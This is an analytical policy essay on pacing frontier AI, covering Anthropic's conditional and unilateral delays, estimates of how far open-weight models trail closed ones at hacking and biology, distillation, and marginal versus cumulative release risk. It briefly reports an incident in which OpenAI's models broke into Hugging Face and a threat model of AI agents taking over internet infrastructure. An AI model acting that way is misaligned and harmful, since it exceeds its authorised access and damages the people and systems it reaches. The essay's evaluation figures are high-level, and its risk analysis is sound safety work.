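A company's policy covers only that company. In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked governments in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to slow the growth of the most advanced models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. Because they asked governments to act, the slowdown they want would also cover their employers' competitors.

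Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed the letter, as saying that most of the signatories he knows want to slow AI progress temporarily, but to a rate still much faster than today's. They seem to expect progress to accelerate sharply and want to limit this. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan summarise their review of the letter's claims for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but were less sure how much this automation would speed up improvements in AI's abilities.

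Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan in three steps, of which Anthropic took on one alone:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this whatever others did, and asked governments to require it of other companies.
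2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult for competitors, so it needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei said he changed his mind about speed because of the acceleration since the summer and the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about misalignment from them, but he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce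 the risk.

The division between the steps follows the same logic as Appendix A. Admitting evaluators means giving up some secrecy and convenience, but it doesn't let a competitor overtake Anthropic, so the company can do it alone. Slowing down could let a competitor overtake it, so Amodei makes that depend on others. The first step also makes the others more feasible, because a company is more likely to slow down if independent people can confirm that its competitors have done so. This doesn't help with Chinese developers unless they admit evaluators as well, because an evaluator inside Anthropic can't report what Moonshot is about to publish.

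On November 30 Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposed five elements for a law:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models;
- they would have to submit to testing and audits;
- they would have to admit embedded evaluators;
- a speed limit would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement;
- the government would pace the frontier more generally.

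He still called a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) had reported in October that Anthropic was preparing a separate policy proposal on the speed of research.

Anthropic also went further on its own. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei had also disclosed a training delay. Amodei presented the company's voluntary actions as first steps towards following his proposed law before it passes.

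Anthropic made its promises to delay conditional in February, but by November it was holding models back without waiting for its competitors to do the same. These positions are consistent if the company wants to keep its freedom to decide, but outsiders then have to rely on its judgement from month to month. The hardest test would come if a Chinese developer published a model comparable to those Anthropic is withholding.

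Amodei responds to the fear that China would overtake a slower America by arguing that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, according to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This argument addresses who builds the most powerful models, but it is less helpful on misuse, because a weaker Chinese model can still be dangerous once anyone can download it, even if the United States is several months ahead.

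### Criticisms and replies

Critics can fairly object that Anthropic has promised to delay only when delaying is easy. If the company is far ahead, it is unlikely to lose its lead by delaying, and if every competitor is careful, being careful puts it at no disadvantage. It has promised nothing for the difficult case, in which a reckless competitor is close behind.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the commitments solve this problem. It calls them "necessarily high-level and limited" and hopes they will help developers who invest in safety avoid racing each other by mistake. That is a reasonable aim in an assurance game, but the commitments would do little about a company or government that would publish anyway. Some of Anthropic's competitors might also welcome its pause as a chance to catch up.

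Another objection is that each firm judges its own rivals. Anthropic decides whether it has a significant lead, and OpenAI decides whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable. Both would gain commercially from an answer that let them proceed. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation in Appendix A applies and will have to use its best judgement. Open weights reduce this problem because outsiders can test published models, but outsiders still can't test what a Chinese developer is training in private. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough.

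The trigger is also hard to measure. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in versions 3.1 and 3.4, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A legal limit on the speed of AI development would face the same problem, and competitors' lawyers would argue over the definition.

Williams and Freund disliked the February change at first but viewed it more favourably after studying it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which is what it did. They preferred the last option because honesty about real constraints seemed better than a commitment the company would not follow.

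They still thought that Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the promise. A pause would also have been a credible warning that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and it might have prompted governments to act. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect. They also reported that some people had lost trust in the company because it had let the old promise appear more binding than it was, and they feared that other companies might respond by weakening their own promises without also becoming more open. They added that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Karnofsky says sufficient regulation doesn't look likely, which explains why the company doesn't rely on it but is a weak reason to ask for it less forcefully.

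Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, objects to the wider "Race to the Top" strategy. In Mowshowitz's view, the safety practices that other companies copy from Anthropic are still inadequate, so they do not make up for the faster race that Anthropic's lead encourages. The same criticism applies to Anthropic's promise to adopt competitors' better safeguards, since this raises it only to the standard of the best company in the field.

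Some remedies do not require trusting a competitor. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or require its board to approve any model above a certain level of ability. Such promises would be a relatively small burden, and a Chinese release would give the company no reason to abandon them. A developer could also make part of its restraint unconditional. For instance, it could refuse to publish the weights of any model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, whatever others do, but still set its training speed according to theirs.

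## How far behind open models are, and how much they owe to the leader

Much of the dispute over restraint depends on two quantities in the formula. L is the number of months before a comparable model becomes public, and d is any further delay that restraint causes. Researchers have measured L many times, with results ranging from about two to ten months. There is less evidence on d, and it is mostly indirect.

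### Three estimates of the lag

Every estimate works in roughly the same way. Researchers score an open model on a set of tests, find the earliest closed model with about the same score, and count the months between the two.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier at cyberattacks. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out how an unfamiliar program functions. The open model GLM-5.2 did as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers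 this result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind and because a model with the necessary hacking skill may still get stuck if it can't sustain a long plan.

Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyberattack capability. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, measured the gap with an index that combines many security tests into one score. In October, GLM-5.3 led the open models with 160 points, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

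The lag is shorter for general ability. Raschka compared each open model with closed models sold to the public, using an index whose scale stays the same when its tests change. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on November 4, matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 it was 93 days behind.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they stop counting on different days. An open model's lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, which is why Kimi K3.1 Pro's went from 64 days to 93. Epoch AI counted to mid-October, although Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August. If the count stops in August, the same scores give a lag of four to five months, close to the US government's estimate of about four. The formula should use the lag at publication, because L ends when people can download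 a model with the capability.

L also depends on who is downloading, because someone with only a home computer has to wait for a model small enough to run on it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the models that fit on consumer graphics cards in August 2025 matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

The size of the gap depends more on the domain. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on joint testing by the British and American institutes, found a much larger gap in hacking. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also asked it to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. It never achieved the most serious outcome,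 running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) compared Kimi K3's arrival with Amodei's May estimate of how far China lagged in cyber capabilities. Kimi K3 was a poor test of that estimate because it was strong overall but comparatively weak at hacking.

The choice of tests can change the result even within one domain. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It chose the benchmarks in advance, and some of them were private. DeepSeek's own results implied the model was about two months behind, whereas CAISI's implied eight. V4 Pro solved 74% of a public set of programming problems and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. The gap was wider on a private test that requires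 rewriting a program in another programming language, where V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

CAISI combines its benchmarks using a method from educational testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then expresses ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were about 14 times as good. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

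Easy tests hide such differences. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave that model a higher score than Claude Mythos Preview on one set of school mathematics problems, 97.8% against 95.0%, because both had nearly reached the maximum. On the private programming test, Mythos Preview scored 80% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%. A general index that gives much weight to tests most models now pass will therefore show a short lag. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another widely quoted general score, and its figures for the same two models are much lower than CAISI's:

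| Test | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| General index, from *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, from AISI | 5 months | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack, from AISI | More than 7 months | Nearly 7 months |
| General benchmarks, some of them private, from CAISI | About 8 months | About 6 months |

*How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, or the questions may end up in the training data. Distillation could have a similar effect if the developer's prompts resemble popular tests. The private tests may also cover skills that open developers have neglected. Whatever the reason, an attacker's task is unlikely to look like a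 public benchmark, so the longer estimates are probably the better guide.

However, AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, and open models are cheaper to run. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4 Pro about 71 times. Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls. Kimi K3 did, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the best closed models.

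Finally, most estimates ignore models that the leader has not released. Measuring the lag from the announcement of Mythos Preview, for instance, leaves out the previous two months, when Anthropic already had such a model. The problem will get worse if developers hold back more models. Because Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, open models could appear to catch up with those on public sale without getting any closer to Anthropic's unreleased ones.

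### Whether the lag is shrinking

In hacking, the gap probably shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. In AISI's internal tests, open models released from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind, while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind. AISI cautioned that this did not show whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made. GLM-5.3 largely repeated them. On the Chrome test, GLM-5.2 had scored 21% in CAISI's evaluation. Z.ai's own figure for GLM-5.3, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, is 54%, close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, but Mythos 5 had reached 78% by then.

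In general ability the trend is less clear. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag falling from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. But the gap in that series was widest in December 2024, so comparing that month with any later date shows a decline. In Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro were 95 and 64 days behind in 2026. Epoch AI's average was about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1, although R1's lag is the longest of the four quoted here from Raschka.

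These series differ partly because no single set of tests works for the whole period. A benchmark that separated the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore divides the years since 2022 into eras and compares models on the benchmarks that mattered in each.

Mozilla avoids some of the problem by using data from METR, an independent evaluator, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind and that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. It also finds that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But growth rates estimated over such a short period are uncertain, and Mozilla's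 figures predate the autumn's strongest closed models.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If the leaders speed up, they make more progress in four months than before. In October, GLM-5.3 was 5 points behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index, but 11 points behind the best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

In the worked example, which used invented figures for harm and cost, restraint broke even at a lag of about 2.7 months. All the estimates of the lag in hacking are longer than that, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's general lag at publication was shorter, at 64 days. A developer could therefore have good reason to withhold a model because of its hacking ability, but little reason to withhold one that is only better at writing or programming.

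### What distillation contributes

A lag of a few months could mean that Chinese developers are doing most of the work themselves, slightly later than their American competitors, or that they depend on American models to keep up. A leader's restraint would slow them much only in the second case.

The best evidence of dependence is that Chinese companies appear to have evaded a ban on a large scale to obtain outputs from American models, which they would hardly have done if the outputs were useless to them. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It later made a similar allegation about Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, and the White House took up the issue in an April 2026 memorandum.

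It is harder to say how useful the outputs were. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, 16 million of them would contain 32 billion tokens. Developers first train a large model on trillions of tokens, so the distilled data would add well under 1% to that. The data could matter much more in post-training, when developers later teach the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. That stage needs far fewer examples, and their quality matters more.

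DeepSeek has denied the charge for one model, R1. It told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that it had trained R1's base model on web pages, some of which contain text written by AI.

Z.ai was not among the three companies that Anthropic named in February, but it has also come under suspicion. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Graphistry had found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating security incidents, but CAISI found it well behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. On the Chrome test it scored 21%, against 38% for Opus 4.8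 and 41% for GPT-5.5. Those scores don't rule out distillation, because a distilled model usually performs worse than the original, but they suggest that if Z.ai distilled these models, it obtained much less than their full ability.

GLM-5.3 is the more important case, because it nearly matched Mythos Preview. Blanco reports that, according to Z.ai, its improvements came entirely from post-training on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Distillation helps most in post-training, so this is compatible with copying. But post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. This method suits exploit writing unusually well, because a computer can check whether an exploit works and the model needs no teacher to show it the answer. Z.ai could therefore have made these improvements with or without copying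 from American models.

A controlled experiment could measure how much distillation adds at a given stage, which a count of exchanges cannot do. A laboratory would post-train two copies of the same base model with equal amounts of computing, one with a stronger model's outputs and one without, and compare the results on private tests.

### Original work and computing power

Chinese laboratories have also developed their own methods. DeepSeek designed a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the others, that uses much less memory when the model runs. It also devised GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power, and used it to train R1. A company that can do this would keep improving its models if American ones disappeared from the market, though perhaps more slowly.

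Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes the Moonshot model's strength more to good execution in known areas, including data, algorithms and architecture, than to new ideas. It notes that Moonshot had "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic and OpenAI. By contrast, it attributes DeepSeek's success with R1 to speed, because DeepSeek turned to reasoning models sooner than many American companies did.

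A follower can also learn from a leader without copying any outputs. It may read the leader's papers, hire the leader's former employees, or simply learn that something is possible and therefore worth the expense of trying. When Anthropic announced in April that a model could write sophisticated exploits on its own, every other developer learned that this was possible, even though Anthropic withheld the model. To prevent that, Anthropic would have had to keep quiet, and then it could not have warned the owners of vulnerable software so openly.

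Computing power limits followers no matter what they learn from the leader. Developers need it to train models, to run the experiments they use to decide what to train next, and to serve customers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

As a rough calculation, if better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a developer with a seventh of the leader's computing would reach that ability about 21 months after the leader. If they reduce it by nine-tenths each year, the delay would be about ten months. Most of the measured lags are shorter than either.

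Chinese developers are therefore doing better than their country's share of chips would suggest. Distillation, efficient methods and learning from published work could each explain some of this. The national shares may also exaggerate a single Chinese laboratory's disadvantage. Several American developers divide the American chips and use many of them to serve customers, while Chinese companies can rent chips abroad.

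A shortage of chips and dependence on the leader may reinforce each other. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing because most attempts at a hard task fail. A developer that can buy worked solutions from a stronger model can skip many of those failed attempts. The fewer chips a follower has, the more it gains from distillation, and the more it loses if the leader stops selling access. In the formula, d would then be larger for a follower with few chips than for one with many.

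### What would show that a pause slows followers

If followers depend heavily on the leader's public models, they should take longer to match an ability that the leader never sold. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, which allows a rough comparison. The US government estimates that GLM-5.2, which equalled a model on general sale, was about four months behind at hacking. It estimates about the same lag for GLM-5.3, which nearly equalled Mythos Preview, so withholding that model added no visible delay.

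This is only weak evidence that d is zero, because followers could still learn from models on public sale. One of these, GPT-5.5, came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and scored only 3 points lower on Epoch AI's hacking index. The comparison suggests that one company gains little delay by withholding a model while a competitor sells one nearly as good. It doesn't show what would happen if every leading developer withheld such models.

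OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, provides an older test. When OpenAI released it in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's step-by-step reasoning. Competitors could still copy the answers, but not the reasoning that led to them, which is the most valuable part for training. DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days later. That is longer than the lag of either Kimi model in Raschka's figures, so hiding the reasoning may have delayed DeepSeek by some weeks, though DeepSeek may equally have needed that time to master a new technique. Either way, a near equal appeared within five months despite the hidden reasoning.

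The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is less informative. Cyber Security News reports that US export controls suspended foreign access to Mythos and Fable, and argues that the release of GLM-5.2 casts doubt on whether such a block stops adversaries from developing similar abilities. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, a week after Fable 5 went on sale, and must have done nearly all the training before a suspension could affect it. The interruption was also too short to have a detectable effect. Even if 40% of a follower's progress depended on new American models, losing them for three weeks would delay it by about eight days, far less than the differences between estimates of the lag.

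A convincing test of whether open models depend on closed ones would need a longer pause by all the leading American developers. If open models then passed the best closed model still on sale at about their usual speed, that would show they did not need a leader to learn from. If they approached its level and then slowed sharply, that would be good evidence of dependence, provided their supply of chips had not changed at the same time. Researchers would need private tests, because a follower could keep improving its scores on public ones without becoming more capable. Anthropic's present pause does not provide this test, because OpenAI and Google still sell models of similar ability.

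## How much danger a comparable open model adds

Two models with similar scores can add different amounts of danger, because the second may be better at one kind of attack, cheaper to run or less well guarded. These differences determine s in the formula, the share of the harm a developer still avoids by holding back after its rival has published.

### OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss

OpenAI documented a decision of this kind when it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The models involved are now far behind, so the case matters more for its reasoning than for its scores. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company investigated in addition to its usual tests. The first, about absolute danger, was whether attackers could retrain the model until it reached "High" ability in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, "High" meant giving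 novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The second, about marginal risk, was whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

Attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, so OpenAI built and tested worst-case versions of its model, one for biology and one for hacking, in addition to testing the version it planned to publish (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below the High level. In biology, they also compared them with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

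| Test | Worst-case gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long questions about biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Significantly better |
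| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated network attacks, without hints | Both failed all of them | Not compared |

In the model card, which covers the final version, o3 is slightly ahead on practical knowledge too. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran four more biology tests. On these, the worst-case model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528.

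Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while this work was under way, so OpenAI added them to the comparison and found both competitive with its worst-case model in biology. The two releases had therefore lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss within weeks.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the worst-case versions did not reach the High level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do, and OpenAI published the weights.

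The comparison was strict in that OpenAI had strengthened only its own model, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous beside its rivals. But it relied on test scores alone, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use might also matter. A model that adds no new ability can still put an existing ability within reach of many more people if it is easier to run. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b, with 117 billion weights, to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while R1-0528 has 671 billion weights and Kimi K2 about a trillion.

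### What evaluators found in 2026

Open models have improved so much at hacking since then that OpenAI's results are weak evidence about current ones. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began to solve some of the scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is due less to security knowledge than to reliability, such as keeping a long operation coherent and recovering from setbacks.

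The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot published the weights. They found it well behind the best American models but clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the Chrome exploit test, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and on average got six steps further in the simulated network attack. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't extend to well-protected organisations.

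Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks after that test. The company had trained the model specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

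On the Chrome test, the best score for an open model rose from 24% in June to 32% in July and, by Z.ai's account, 54% in August. The second and third open releases clearly mattered in this case. In late July, publishing a model equal to Kimi K3 would have added little to what attackers could already download, but publishing Claude Mythos Preview would have added a great deal, because Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target.

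High scores at finding flaws can also overstate how useful a model is. The security company Semgrep tested whether Kimi K3 could find one common flaw, which lets a website's users open records belonging to other people. Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* reports that the results look weaker after accounting for precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. Low precision probably hinders defenders more than attackers, because an attacker can often rule out false alarms by trying each one, while a volunteer maintainer has to investigate them.

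### The same ability with and without safeguards

The institutes switch off the filters on American closed models when they measure ability, but the public gets those models with the filters on. An open model with the same score is therefore more useful to an attacker.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. In CAISI's tests, the model refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks whose prompts showed no bad intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI treats these results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

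AISI points out that refusals are only one layer of protection, and that a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the others for good, such as monitoring and banning users.

When two equally dangerous models are released with open weights, the first release adds most of the danger. Suppose a closed model and an open one can each complete 50 out of 100 attacks, and the closed model's safeguards stop four-fifths of attempts. Attackers would then succeed 10 times with the closed model and 50 times with the open one. Publishing the closed model's weights would add 40 successes if no comparable open model existed, but almost none for attackers who could already use one.

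The safeguards on the closed service still do some good after a comparable open model is published, because they stop people who would misuse a convenient website but would not set up an open model. Commey's results suggested that this casual group matters a good deal.

### Kimi K3 as the baseline for another release

In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", meaning that it makes no material difference compared with similar open models. One of those models was Kimi K3, which a Chinese company had released in July, so that release became part of Reflection AI's case for publishing Beam.

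Reflection compared Beam with twelve other open models. All thirteen scored between 48% and 61% on a written test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, above the human expert reference score of 31%. Beam scored highest, one point ahead of Kimi K3, but Kimi K3 scored about ten points higher than Beam on both general and advanced biology. Kimi K3 also scored 46% to Beam's 28% on a practical task that involved evading DNA order screening. Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while ten of the other models refused 36% or fewer. Such refusals help against people who use a model without modifying it.

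Reflection also ran a trial with novices, because written tests don't show whether a novice could do anything with the answers. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. However, 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total.

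Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but the trial is too small to support that, and the company itself says the results are not statistically significant. The trial had no group working without an AI model, so it could not measure how much either model helps, only how the two compare. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The single high score also deserves more attention than the average, because a biological attack needs only one person who succeeds. The trial gives some evidence for the narrower claim that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3, and a marginal-risk decision requires only that claim.

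### How small additions accumulate

Each developer that reasons this way compares its model with the latest ones, and later developers then include that model in their own comparisons. Suppose that each release adds a tenth to the danger of the last, and that every developer considers this increase acceptable. The table starts from a danger of 1. Its last column shows the danger if defenders also remove a tenth of it after each release.

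| Number of releases | Danger without better defences | Danger if defenders remove a tenth each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 0.82 |

If each release increases the danger by a tenth, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6, even if no developer does anything it considers unacceptable. Bengio and colleagues warned about this cumulative risk in the *International AI Safety Report*. Wallace and colleagues raised it about their own company's method, and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Small increases are also hard to detect. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide, so a developer could increase the danger by a tenth without being able to measure it.

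The argument for the marginal test is that a developer controls only its own release. If the tenth developer in the example holds back, the danger stays at 2.36 instead of rising to 2.59, but it does not return to 1. That developer would give up all the benefits of its release to prevent a small part of the total danger. An absolute test would in effect make it responsible for the nine earlier releases as well. The most careful developers would probably obey such a test while others kept publishing.

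This is a good argument about a single company's decision. It is much weaker for a government or group of governments that can influence all ten releases. A fixed ceiling of 1.5 would have allowed the first four releases and stopped the fifth. Developers can also use both a fixed test and a relative one, as OpenAI did when it asked whether gpt-oss could reach the High level, regardless of what other models could do. A purely relative rating such as Reflection's cannot rule out a release as long as someone else has already published something similar.

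The guidance that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai includes fixed limits. Tse and colleagues adopt "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning, in areas that include hacking and biological threats. They want developers to set more cautious thresholds for open releases than for closed ones, because nobody can restrict an open model once it is released. Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, has therefore accepted in principle that comparing a model with its rivals is not enough to justify releasing it, although the guidance doesn't bind the company.

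A baseline also depends on who the attacker is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers often leave this vague, and proposes that they specify an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. The same open model might add nothing for a state laboratory but a good deal for a small group with some training. Two developers who assume different attackers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same scores.

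### Why software differs from biology

The last column of the table is more realistic for software than for biology. When someone finds a flaw in a program, the maintainer can fix it once and send the fix to every user. A model that finds flaws can often help write the fixes too. As owners repair the flaws that a given open model can find, that model becomes less dangerous, even though copies still circulate.

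But repairs don't happen automatically. Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than maintainers could patch them, and Kimi K3 seemed able to attack small organisations that install updates late. If defenders removed only 5% of the danger after each release instead of 10%, ten releases would still raise the danger by about 55%.

Defences against a new pathogen take much longer to deploy than a software update. The first covid vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Better air filtration, disease surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment would help against many pathogens, but governments need years to put them in place. A model that could help someone make a pandemic virus would therefore remain nearly as dangerous several years after its release.

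But biological attacks are harder to carry out. The attacker needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and a mistake at any stage can ruin the attempt. This may be why models that outscore experts on written tests helped most of the novices in Reflection's trial so little. It also makes matching scores a poor reason to dismiss the next release. If today's open models don't yet help novices enough to succeed, a slightly better one might be the first that does.

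Amodei disputes the industry letter's claim that wide access to capable models favours defenders. Zhang gives reasons to expect attackers to gain more from AI in the short term. An attacker needs only one working flaw among all those a defender has to protect against. Organisations also hesitate to trust unreliable AI tools inside their most important systems, a concern attackers don't have.

The letter's claim is strongest for organisations that can act quickly, as Hugging Face did in July. But publication gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day, so defenders lose the head start that early access would give them. The claim is weak in biology even if defenders get a head start, because a model may help design a vaccine in days but cannot shorten clinical trials and manufacturing nearly as much.

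A developer therefore has different reasons to withhold a model in the two fields. In software, withholding a model is most useful before a comparable one is public, and it loses much of its value as repairs spread. In biology, the priority is to avoid being the first to publish a dangerous ability. Once another developer has published it, withholding an equally capable model achieves much less, but withholding a more capable one may still be worthwhile for years.

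### Hardware as a partial barrier

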